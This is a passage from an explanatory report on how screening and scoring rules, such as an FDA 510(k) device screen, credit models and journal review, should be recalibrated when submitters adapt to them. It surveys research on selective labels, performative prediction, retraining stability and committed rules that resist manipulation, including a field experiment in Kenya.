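For medical devices, a held-out group would be easier to defend than random acceptance, because the held-out devices would still get the ordinary FDA review. If the agency held out 10% of submissions, about 36 devices a year that the screen would have rejected would go to review instead, and the workload cut would fall from 40.5% to about 36.5%. If committees cleared these devices, as the replay assumes, they would lead to the same ten recalls a year as random acceptance. The agency would also get outcomes for the whole range of scores.

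The FDA should choose the held-out group only after submissions arrive and keep the choice secret. Firms would then prepare every application for the screen, and the group would include disguised devices in the normal proportion. The FDA needs to recalibrate on this population, but the recalls would still take years to appear.

### Random audits

Audits can produce evidence sooner. The FDA could send a random sample of rejected devices to a laboratory, and a journal could send some of the papers it rejected automatically to referees. Nobody has to put a suspect device on the market, and the results can arrive within months. The audits mainly require laboratory tests and referees' time.

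Audits are limited because they provide an expert's judgment or a test result, not the outcome itself. A device can pass every laboratory test and still fail after three years in patients. To learn how well the tests predict recalls, the FDA would also have to audit some accepted devices and follow them. A lender has an even harder task, since it can check a rejected applicant's income but can't observe whether they would have repaid the loan.

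### When random acceptance is out of the question

No regulator could justify using a lottery to approve a ventilator that its reviewers expected to fail. The FDA could exclude life-sustaining devices from the lottery, since they make up only 2.9% of the archive, but it would then learn nothing about the life-sustaining devices its screen rejected. The law also requires a finding of substantial equivalence, so a lottery could include only devices that met that standard. In lending, rules that require lenders to check whether a borrower can afford the loan would exclude some applicants from a lottery.

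*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses consistent judgments by experts as a partial substitute for missing outcomes. It studies a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where outcomes exist only for the cases that staff decide to pursue. In simulations, the method usually did better than the alternatives, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

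Without any such evidence, an organisation can still calculate the range that must contain the true rate. In the 510(k) test set, the screen would let through 663 devices with a recall. If none of the 1,158 rejected devices would have been recalled, the recall rate for all 9,572 submissions would be 6.9%. If all of them would have been, it would be 19.0%. If the FDA is willing to assume that rejected devices are at least as risky as those sent to committees, and that no more than 40% of the rejected devices would be recalled, the range narrows to between 8.1% and 11.8%.

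*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for cases where the decision-maker saw information that the algorithm lacks. Its exact estimates require assuming that the recorded features account for who was accepted and that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance. A fixed rejection threshold violates the second assumption.

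Such ranges are useful for overall rates when the screen rejects few cases. They don't help determine whether a rejected group's score is accurate, because without further assumptions the range for that group runs from 0% to 100%. To find out whether the new sensor is safe, the FDA would have to test some of the devices that use it or let some go on sale.

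## Whether repeated retraining settles, and on what

The last premise to test in the argument for periodic recalibration is that people will not respond to an updated rule in ways that undo the update. Even if an organisation immediately learned the outcome of every submission, including the ones it rejected, each update could change what people submit and make another update necessary the next year. Repeated retraining may settle on one model or keep swinging back and forth, and if it settles, the model may be a poor one.

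### Retraining as a loop

Perdomo and colleagues developed the theory of performative prediction to study this loop. They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the population that results from using it:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity. It fits each new model to the population that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

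Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. If it settles, it settles on a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the population that results from its own use, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. To find it, an organisation has to consider how the population would change if it used a different model, whereas retraining compares models on fixed data.

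The theory also covers recalibration, where θ contains only the numbers that the update can change, such as an intercept or a pair of thresholds.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θX, and the true chance is

0.5 + μX + bθX

Here μ is the feature's own effect, and b is the strength of the feedback from the forecast to the outcome. If μ = 0.2 and b = 0.25, a model fitted to data from before anyone used a forecast has θ = 0.20. Once this model is in use, the feature's total effect is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.25, so retraining gives θ = 0.25. The next round gives 0.2625, and later rounds approach 0.267.

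| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance when X = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal model has a lower error because it exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. An organisation that retrained after using the optimal model, θ = 0.40, would abandon it, because on the data it produces, θ = 0.30 appears to cut the error from 0.170 to 0.160. After the coin has responded to the change, the error is 0.175.

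A model with lower error can lead to worse outcomes. If heads meant default and the feedback came from interest rates, a bank using the optimal model would push more of its risky borrowers into default. "Optimal" only means that the model does best on the chosen loss, so the organisation has to choose a loss that reflects what it wants.

The coin is a self-fulfilling case, because a higher forecast makes heads more likely. Masking has the opposite effect, because submitters disguise a feature more as the screen gives it more weight, which makes the feature less informative. With b = −0.25 in the same formulas, the model fitted to old data still has θ = 0.20, and retraining lowers this to 0.16 in the stable model. The optimal model has θ = 0.133, so retraining does not reduce the weight on the feature enough.

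A stable model can also be the optimal one. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, describe a route on which a forecast of a slow trip keeps drivers away. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each minute forecast above 30 shortens the trip by 0.25 minutes (b = −0.25). On a rainy day, a forecast of 40 minutes leads to a trip of 37.5, a forecast of 37.5 leads to one of about 38.1, and retraining settles on 38. That forecast has no error, so no other model can do better. In the coin example, some error always remains, and the forecast can change its size.

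### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model if

s < γ / β

- The sensitivity s limits how much the population responds. If two models differ by some amount, their populations differ by at most s times that amount. The distance between populations is the average distance that data points have to move to turn one into the other.
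- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. If γ is large, the data clearly favour one model, and a small change in the data can't move it far.
- The smoothness β limits how much a change in one data point can change the slope of the loss. A small β means that no small change in the data has a large effect on the fit.

In the coin example, s is the absolute value of b, and γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

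The proof compares what happens to two different models after one round of retraining. Call the distance between them d.

1. Their populations are at most s · d apart.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given model therefore differs between the two populations by at most β · s · d.
3. The best model for the first population has a slope of zero there. On the second population, the slope at the same model is at most β · s · d.
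4. By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best model. The best model for the second population is therefore at most (sβ/γ) · d away.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

The factor also determines how long convergence takes. At 0.5, seven rounds remove 99% of the distance to the stable model, but at 0.95 this takes 90 rounds, or 90 years for a regulator that updates its model once a year. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that this factor also determines whether valid guarantees about a prediction's uncertainty can be achieved.

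Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may fail to settle if any one of the conditions is dropped. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature, and θ can range from −1 to 1. Retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, however weak the response is. Adding a penalty for large weights supplies the missing curvature.

### The simulated lender

The researchers tested the theorem on a public credit dataset of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated lender fitted a logistic regression with ten features and retrained it repeatedly. Applicants could change three of the features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. Changing these features had no effect on whether they defaulted, so the simulation models masking.

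Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded strongly. In a version with two features, the model visibly oscillated under strong responses. The theorem guaranteed convergence for only one of the response strengths tested, so its condition can be stricter than a real case requires.

The masking in this simulation is unusually mild because every applicant shifts the three features by the same amounts, whatever their true risk. For any given set of weights, this lowers all the applicants' log-odds equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, so an intercept shift could undo it. The experiment shows that retraining can settle when submitters mask, but it doesn't test the harder case, in which risky submitters make themselves look like safe ones.

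### The case for retraining under strong feedback

The theorem covers only weak responses, but Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can work under much stronger ones. Hardt assumes that for submissions with features X, the average outcome is

signal(X) + b · prediction(X)

The signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video. The signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If the organisation retrains by least squares, with a penalty δ on the square of each prediction, each round gives

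new prediction = (signal + b · old prediction) / (1 + δ)

The table follows one submission with a signal of 1, starting from a prediction of 1.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 | b = −1.2, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.63 | −0.49 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 0.69 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
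| Limit | 2.00 | 0.67 | none | 0.37 |

With b = 0.5, the predictions rise steadily to twice the signal. With b = −0.5, they alternate above and below two-thirds of the signal before settling there. With b = −1.2, each swing is 20% larger than the last. The penalty changes the factor from −1.2 to −1.2 / 1.5 = −0.8, so the swings shrink.

In general, retraining converges whenever the size of b is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. If b is 3, the predictions without a penalty go 1, 4, 13, 40, but with a penalty of 4 they settle at 0.5. In the limit, every prediction is the signal multiplied by the same positive number, so the model ranks submissions by the signal even if the feedback is much stronger. Hardt calls this converging to the signal's direction.

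This is good for discrimination, but calibration can still be poor. In the last column of the table, the model predicts 0.37 and the average outcome is 1 − 1.2 × 0.37 = 0.56. A screen with fixed thresholds would make systematic mistakes on such scores. Hardt shows how to correct the scale if b is known, and how to estimate b from two rounds of retraining. In the column for b = −1.2, the first two changes are −1.2 and +1.44, and dividing the second by the first gives b. The organisation could then move directly to the stable prediction, 1 / (1 + 1.2) = 0.45.

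That shortcut requires precise data and a constant b. Hardt points out that if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates b. A device regulator would also need outcomes from several successive versions of its screen, which could take a decade or more to collect. If b is −1.2, the regulator would have to stop unpenalised retraining once it reached 0.45, because further rounds would magnify any small error.

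Where only the ranking matters, an organisation can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's ranking under positive feedback of any strength. If a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, a measure of the remaining error is guaranteed to shrink by at least 10% per round. Cutting it by 90% could take 22 rounds, or about three weeks if the platform retrains daily.

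### Why masking and rejection break the assumptions

Hardt's assumptions allow the model's use to change how common each combination of features is by any amount. The result therefore covers manufacturers who withhold risky-looking devices, provided they know no more about a device's risk than the file shows.

Masking changes the average outcome *given* the features, but not in the way the formula requires. In the earlier example, 30% of the 1,000 high-risk devices and 5% of the 1,000 low-risk ones will be recalled. The recall rate among safe-looking devices depends on how many makers of high-risk devices disguise them. Those makers are responding to the score their devices would get undisguised, not to the score that safe-looking devices get.

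A more general version of Hardt's result applies when the prediction for one kind of case affects the outcomes of another, but only if the effect is proportional. The effect of masking isn't. If 300 makers disguise their devices, the recall rate among safe-looking devices rises from 5% to 10.8%, but another 300 raise it only to 14.4%, and all 1,000 raise it to 17.5%. The number of makers who mask can also jump when the difference in scores becomes large enough to cover their costs.

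Feedback that varies between cases can change the ranking too. Suppose one type of device has a signal of 1.0 and b = −0.5, because its makers can easily change how it looks, while another has a signal of 0.8 and no feedback. The stable predictions are 0.67 and 0.80, which reverses the order of the signals but correctly ranks the outcomes that now occur.

Hardt's idea is still useful where retraining can shift weight onto features that are hard to disguise, such as product type. But the example of 2,000 devices has only one feature, and if all the high-risk makers disguised it, retraining would have no signal to use.

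The proof also requires common support, which means that every combination of features that occurs before the update must still occur in the data after it, even if rarely. Devices that the 510(k) screen rejects have no outcomes, so the screen would break this condition unless the FDA accepted some of them at random or held out a group.

### Settling on the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues prove that when all the conditions hold and retraining converges, the stable model lies within a certain distance of the optimal one, but this bound can be so loose that it rules nothing out. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the *highest* performative risk.

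Their abstract example can be read as one about incentives. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the credit that a screen gives for a voluntary safety test, and let z be the amount of testing that firms do. The organisation's gain is θ · z − θ²/2, where the first term is the benefit of giving credit, which arises only if firms test, and the second is the loss from giving it. Firms test more when the credit is larger, with z = 0.75θ.

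With full credit (θ = 1), firms test at 0.75 and the gain is 0.25. On that year's data, the best credit would be 0.75, with an apparent gain of 0.28. When the organisation makes the change, firms cut their testing to 0.56 and the gain falls to 0.14. The next update lowers the credit to 0.56 and the gain to 0.08. Retraining converges smoothly on no credit, no testing and no gain, the worst available result, even though each update looked like an improvement on the latest data.

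The sensitivity here is 0.75, below the limit of 1 that guarantees convergence. Miller and colleagues show that if the sensitivity is below half that limit, 0.5, and an extra condition on how populations mix holds, the performative risk has no separate local minima, which makes the optimal model much easier to search for. But the organisation still has to estimate how the population responds, or try different rules and observe the results, and retraining on the latest data does neither.

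### Cut-offs, lotteries and hard problems

Many real responses to a model are not smooth, because decisions depend on cut-offs. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite Wisconsin's public schools, where students with predicted scores below a cut-off get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. A small change in a model can move a whole group of similar cases across a cut-off, and then a stable model may not exist.

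In a simple example, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts at most 0.5, and 0 if it predicts more. Retraining on only the latest outcome gives predictions of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each as wrong as possible. Retraining on all past outcomes gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5, the optimal prediction.

Farina and Perdomo prove a result about learning methods with no regret, meaning that over time their average loss is no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If an organisation runs such a method and then picks at random among the models it has used, the resulting mixture is performatively stable. This holds however the population responds, even if the response depends on every earlier model, and it also holds for several organisations that affect one another's data.

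The guarantee is only that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced, and those data may include a great deal of masking. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can still be the worst available. A regulator would also find it hard to defend choosing each device's rule at random, since two identical devices could get different decisions.

The number of deployments is another obstacle. A second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, gives a method that needs roughly d · ln(1/e) deployments for a model with d weights and an allowed error of e. It also proves that in the worst case no method can do much better when e is small. With 17 weights and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 80 deployments, ignoring constants. A large online platform might manage that in a few years, but a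 regulator that updates annually could not.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once sβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They also warn that adding a penalty to force convergence may remove the meaningful equilibria.

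This means that no general-purpose updating method can be guaranteed to find a stable model quickly when submitters respond strongly. A particular screen may still be tractable, since the hard cases are worst cases with many interacting weights. The result doesn't contradict Hardt. Some of the hard cases also have a linear response, but they bound the model's weights, while Hardt leaves predictions unbounded and allows their scale to change.

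### Several screens and slow responses

Lenders and journals share their submitters with competitors, so one organisation's update can change another's data. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, represent these influences in a matrix with one row and one column for each organisation. Each entry is an upper bound on how far a change in one organisation's model can move another's best model. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor, is below 1.

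Suppose each of two lenders has an effect of 0.3 on its own best model and 0.8 on the other's. Either lender's model would settle quickly on its own. Together, their growth factor is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so a disturbance that affects both could grow by 10% each round. If only one lender affects the other, the factor is 0.3 and both models settle. A lender that tested its own updates in isolation could not tell these two cases apart.

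A penalty would lower these numbers, but Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that it would generally also change the equilibrium. They explain that the numbers are hard to measure because each describes what would have happened if another organisation had used a different model, and because an outside shock can change one lender's model and another's data at the same time. A factor above 1 doesn't prove instability, because the entries are upper limits.

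The theory so far assumes that submitters adjust fully before the next update. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj let the population depend on its own past as well as on the current model. Their condition for convergence, s / (1 − s) < γ / β, is stricter. If γ and β are equal, s must be below 0.5 instead of 1. In their counterexample, the new population is 1 plus s times the old population plus s times the model. With s = 0.6, repeated retraining gives 1, 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and the values keep growing.

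Brown and colleagues also repeated the credit simulation with applicants who either responded gradually or were split into three groups, each reacting to a different past model. Retraining still converged when responses were weak, but strong responses produced regular cycles, which had not appeared in the original simulation.

Slow adjustment can also help. In the unstable column of the table above, with b = −1.2 and no penalty, if only half of the population responds to each new model while the rest stays as it was, the predictions go 1, 0.40, 0.46, 0.454 and settle at 0.45. If submitters respond at once, an organisation can get the same result by moving its model only halfway towards the newly fitted one each time. This avoids the bias that a penalty adds, but it doesn't work if b is above 1, because the predictions then keep moving in the same direction. The right pace for updates therefore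 depends on the sign and strength of the feedback and on how fast submitters react, and nobody has measured any of these for medical devices.

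## Recalibrating against submitters who adapt

An organisation that refits its model to the latest data treats submitters' current behaviour as fixed. If they are masking, it will rely too heavily on the features they disguise, even if it knows every outcome and its model stops changing from one refit to the next. The organisation can instead commit to a rule. To do this, it works out how submitters would respond to each possible rule, chooses the one that will do best after they respond, and keeps it even when another would fit new data better.

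### A model with one masked feature

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, compare the two approaches in a model simple enough to solve by hand. In the model, a higher score is better for the submitter.

Each submission has a true quality q, with mean 0 and variance 1. The organisation sees one feature, x, and gives the submission a score of w · x plus a constant. Without masking, x equals q. Raising x by an amount d gains the submitter w · d in score and costs d²/(2g), where g is the submitter's masking ability. The best choice is d = w · g, so

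x = q + w · g

Masking ability varies between submitters with variance k and is unrelated to quality. If everyone had the same ability, the organisation could undo the masking by changing the constant, as the simulated lender could have done. Differences in ability cause the harm, because the organisation can't tell a good submission from a well-disguised one. These differences add noise to x with variance k · w², which grows with the weight.

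Refitting means regressing quality on x. The slope is the covariance of the two, which is 1, divided by the variance of x:

refitted weight = 1 / (1 + k · w²)

With the best constant, the error in a submission's score is (w − 1) · q + w² · (g − average g). The loss in use is the average of its square:

loss = (1 − w)² + k · w⁴

The first term is the loss from using the feature too little, and the second is the loss from masking. Ignoring the feature (w = 0) gives a loss of 1.

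With only one feature, refitting the weight and the constant only rescales the score, so the model covers recalibration as well as retraining. In the model, the organisation learns every outcome before each update, which favours both methods. Submitters know the weight, adjust to it fully before the next update, and can't improve their true quality.

### Refitting settles on too high a weight

Before anyone masks, the feature measures quality perfectly, so fitting to the historical pool gives w = 1. With k = 1, refitting each year then gives the following results.

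| Round | Weight | Loss expected from the latest data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pool | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.271 | 0.356 |
| Limit | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

In the limit, w = 1/(1 + w²), or w³ + w = 1, which gives w = 0.682. The loss at this value is 0.318² + 0.682⁴ = 0.318.

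To find the best committed weight, set the slope of the loss to zero:

−2(1 − w) + 4k · w³ = 0

With k = 1, this becomes 2w³ + w = 1, so w = 0.590 and the loss is 0.410² + 0.590⁴ = 0.289. The weight in round 3 happened to be close to 0.590, but a higher weight fit that round's data better, so the organisation moved away again.

A lower weight does better because submitters mask less when the feature counts for less. At the stable weight, the organisation already makes the best use of its current data, so a small reduction barely lowers accuracy on those data but makes the next data more informative. Lowering w from 0.682 to 0.66 cuts the loss due to noise in the feature from 0.318 to 0.303, and adds a loss of only 0.002 from using the feature less than the new data would justify.

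Rescaling a score can improve its ranking when submitters adapt, because the scale affects how much they mask. It can't improve the ranking of a fixed population. The feature explains 68% of the variation in quality at the stable weight and 74% at the committed weight.

The organisation then has to keep w at 0.590, even though 0.742 looks best on its latest data. Based on those data, the change should reduce the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. But if the organisation makes it, submitters mask more and the loss rises to 0.370.

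### When refitting keeps swinging

Close to the stable weight, each refit multiplies the remaining gap by −2(1 − w). With k = 1 the factor is −0.64, so the gap shrinks. It reaches −1 when the stable weight is 0.5, which happens at k = 4. With k above 4, any small departure from the stable weight grows until refitting alternates between two weights. Each is the refit of the other, and solving the two equations together gives

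w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ · w₂ = 1/k

For k = 10, the organisation alternates between weights of 0.887 and 0.113. In one year it gives the feature the higher weight, submitters mask heavily, and the loss is 6.2. The feature is then nearly worthless in the new data, so the organisation switches to the lower weight. Submitters stop masking, the loss falls to 0.79, and the feature looks reliable again. The average loss is 3.5, compared with 1 for ignoring the feature and 0.567 for the best committed weight, 0.323.

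Moving only halfway to each new fit would end the swings. The weight would settle at 0.393 with a loss of 0.607, not far above the loss of 0.567 under the committed weight. In this model, the best committed weight never improves on the stable weight by more than about 9%, whatever the value of k. The larger benefit of commitment is avoiding the early years and the cycles.

This changes if the weakest submitters are the best at masking. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can then recover almost everything that refitting loses. If the correlation between quality and masking ability is −0.8 and k is 0.25, refitting settles at a loss of 0.375, while the best committed weight gives 0.239. A negative correlation seems possible for medical devices, since makers of risky devices have more reason to learn how to disguise them.

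### Who can commit, and to what

Frankel and Kartik point out that commitment requires market power. A single bank that used credit data less than the latest evidence justified would make worse loans than its competitors, while borrowers would keep masking for the other banks. Competition therefore pushes lenders towards the stable weight. The FDA has no such competitors, so its rule alone would determine how much device makers gain from masking.

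But a public agency may find commitment harder to defend. Its own analysts would report that recalls among predicates deserve more weight than the rule gives them. After a serious recall, critics could say that the agency had ignored evidence in its files, and it could answer only with an estimate of how manufacturers would have behaved under a different rule. The agency could make commitment easier by writing the weight into a published rule with a fixed review date, or by excluding a feature, which is simpler to explain than underusing it.

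The best weight also depends on the organisation's aims. If it also wants to limit the effort submitters put into masking, the case for a low weight is stronger. The best weight can be higher than the stable one if the organisation wants submitters to make that effort, as a school may want students to study, or if masking ability is itself worth selecting for.

The model also assumes that a score has gradual consequences, such as a credit limit that rises with it. The 510(k) screen accepts, defers or rejects, so the figures above don't apply to it directly. Halving every score and every threshold would change nothing. To weaken the incentive, the FDA would have to give the predicate features less weight relative to the others.

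### A threshold that allows for masking

If masking is predictable, the organisation can adjust the threshold to allow for it. In the earlier example, makers could afford to take up to 4 percentage points off a device's score, so a rejection threshold of 18% let through devices with a true risk of up to 22%. If the FDA sets the threshold at 14% instead, makers of devices between 14% and 18% mask and get them accepted, while makers of devices above 18% can't afford to mask enough. The FDA then accepts the same devices it would have accepted at 18% without masking.

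*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a submitter reports its own probability of success and receives a payment that is highest, on average, for an honest report. A high enough report also wins approval. Suppose the organisation wants to approve anyone with a true chance of at least 60%, approval is worth 0.04 to the submitter, and exaggerating by e lowers the expected payment by e². Submitters will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to win approval, so the organisation should approve reports of 80% or more. A submitter at 70% will report 80% and be approved, while one at 55% will not, because it would lose more than approval is worth. The reports are miscalibrated, in that they differ from what submitters believe, but every decision is correct.

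This works only if approval isn't worth too much. If it is worth more than 0.16 in this example, a submitter just below 60% would gain by claiming certainty, and no threshold could exclude it. It also requires that what submitters lose by lying, relative to what they gain from approval, be the same for everyone. If half of the device makers are willing to understate their risk by up to 2 points and half by up to 6, a threshold of 14% rejects some devices with a true risk of 17% and accepts others with a true risk of 19%.

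The two papers recommend opposite kinds of rule because they make opposite assumptions about these differences. If everyone masks to the same extent, a sharp cut-off in the right place sorts submitters perfectly, and Lovén and Tarkoma find worse results with a rule that rises too gradually. But if submitters differ in unknown ways, a sharper rule produces more noise.

Even the adjusted threshold works only if the FDA commits to keeping it. At 14%, no devices would score between 14% and 18%, because their makers would all have used masking to lower the scores. The new data would contain no evidence against returning to 18%, and the 14% threshold would look needlessly strict. If the agency did return to 18%, devices with a true risk of up to 22% would get through again. Under the 14% threshold, makers of acceptable devices with a true risk between 14% and 18% would also spend an average of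 $100,000 each on masking just to get the decision they deserved.

### Journals that adapt to polish

Adapting can also be the better policy. In Bichler and Gopal's model of peer review, able authors tend to produce both better research and better presentation, so polish is some evidence of substance. A journal that keeps adjusting its reviewing to the evidence will go on rewarding polish, and may give it more weight as polish becomes easier to produce. Committing to ignore presentation strengthens the incentive to do substantive work, and this commitment becomes more valuable as polish becomes easier to produce, but the journal loses some information about which papers are good.

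That result is for a pool of genuine papers. If the journal also receives junk, meaning fabricated or trivial papers, the better policy depends on how polished the junk is. Suppose each unit of polish adds 2 percentage points to a paper's chance of endorsement. If genuine papers average five units and junk papers two, rewarding polish gives the genuine papers a 6-point advantage. If AI tools raise the junk papers to eight units, the junk has the 6-point advantage instead. Bichler and Gopal find that adaptive reviewing lets through more junk than the committed rule when the junk is more polished than the genuine work and reviewers reward polish. Otherwise it lets through no more, and sometimes less, which can make the journal's endorsement more credible.

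A journal could tell which case it is in by comparing how well its good papers were presented with how well the papers it later found worthless were. The answer may change quickly as writing tools improve, so a weight that was right two years ago may now favour worthless papers. The choice also affects who submits, and in some versions of the model the policy that leads to more substantive work and a more credible endorsement attracts fewer genuine papers.

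### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a committed rule on people who had money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The app imitated the digital lenders popular in Kenya, which score borrowers on such data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions.

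The experiment had three stages:

1. In control weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. The researchers used these data to learn how phone use relates to income, intelligence and other characteristics.
2. In the next stage, they paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easy each feature was to fake.
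3. Finally, they offered rewards such as "up to 1000 Ksh" (about $10) if the app guessed that a participant was a high earner. They randomly varied the target characteristic, the type of rule, and whether participants saw the formula.

In the second stage, the number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of masking ability found masking about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

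The researchers compared two types of rule, each with at most three features. The standard rule was fitted to behaviour in the control weeks using LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. The committed rule minimised the error expected after participants had responded to it. For income, the committed rule's weight on outgoing texts, which are easy to fake, was 73% lower than the standard rule's, while its weight on outgoing calls was only 13% lower.

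The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across all the target characteristics.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Committed | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23%. The committed rule's error when disclosed was only 9.3% higher than the standard rule's error when secret. The committed rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's when both formulas were disclosed, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance when both were secret.

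Because some participants had helped to produce the estimates of masking costs, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the comparison in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, using people they had never paid to change the behaviours in the rule. With the rule disclosed, the errors were almost the same, at $4.68 and $4.11.

This is good evidence that an organisation can measure masking in advance and design a rule to withstand it. But the setting was favourable because the researchers could pay people to practise masking and knew everyone's true characteristics from a survey. The phone data were also weak predictors, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment compared the committed rule with a standard rule that nobody refitted, so it doesn't show that commitment beats regular retraining.

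Björkegren and colleagues offer only simulations on that question. In one with three features, refitting to the latest data alternated between two rules for 1,000 rounds. The loss estimated from the latest data was always about 2 or less, but the loss in use was usually over 1,000. The committed rule's loss was 6.9. The researchers chose the settings to show how badly retraining can fail, so these figures don't indicate what is typical.

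### Misjudging the response

Commitment relies on an estimate of how submitters will respond, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose an organisation estimates that k is 1 and commits to a weight of 0.590. If the true value is k, its loss will be 0.168 + 0.121k. This is lower than the loss under the stable weight only if k is between about 0.5 and 2, so the true spread of submitters' responses has to be between about 0.7 and 1.4 times the estimate. If k is 10, the loss is 1.38, which is worse than ignoring the feature.

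People are poor at estimating these costs. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people how much they would change each behaviour for money. The answers implied that faking a call was about 1.4 times as costly as faking a text, but the ratio in the experiment was about 14. According to the researchers' model, a rule based on the survey would still have given about four-fifths of the benefit for income, but none for intelligence.

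Rough estimates are sometimes enough. Björkegren and colleagues report that their model overestimated the damage that masking would do to the standard rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 when the formula was disclosed, but the actual error was $4.64. The committed rules still worked, apparently because they avoided the features most open to masking.

Refitting can also correct a committed rule based on poor estimates. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, simulated an organisation that thought masking was twice as costly as it was. Its committed rule had a loss of 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a rule based on the true costs. Two rounds of refitting on all the data so far reduced the loss to 2.5. An organisation that started with the standard rule had a loss of 3,961, and its loss was still 626 after the first refit.

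Fresh data also help estimate how submitters respond. In the one-feature model, an organisation that used a weight of 1 and got 0.5 after refitting could solve 0.5 = 1/(1 + k) to get k = 1. It could then move straight to a weight of 0.590 instead of 0.5. But if something else had made the feature noisier in the same year, this calculation would overstate k. Because recalls are slow to appear, the FDA would do better to estimate the response from how often manufacturers switch predicates.

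### Keeping the thresholds secret

The Kenyan experiment gives some support to the secrecy that Zhalechian and colleagues propose. When participants didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, probably because many of them were guessing. When they saw it, 75% went in the direction the rule rewarded.

Those participants knew only the target characteristic, had a week to respond and had little chance to learn from repeated attempts. A large device manufacturer could learn much more about the 510(k) model from public records and the decisions on its own submissions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who spent months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its approval rules, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

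Secrecy therefore protects best against people who apply once and have little at stake. It is weaker against firms that apply repeatedly, and when it fails, the organisation may not notice until it sees the outcomes. Lenders may also not be free to rely on secrecy, since EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

Many organisations combine secrecy with regular retraining. Björkegren and colleagues criticise this approach because each update responds only to the masking that has already happened. In their results, the committed rule did no worse than the standard one when both were secret, and much better when both were public. This suggests that an organisation that wants to keep its rule secret could still design it as if everyone knew it, with little loss in performance if the secret holds.

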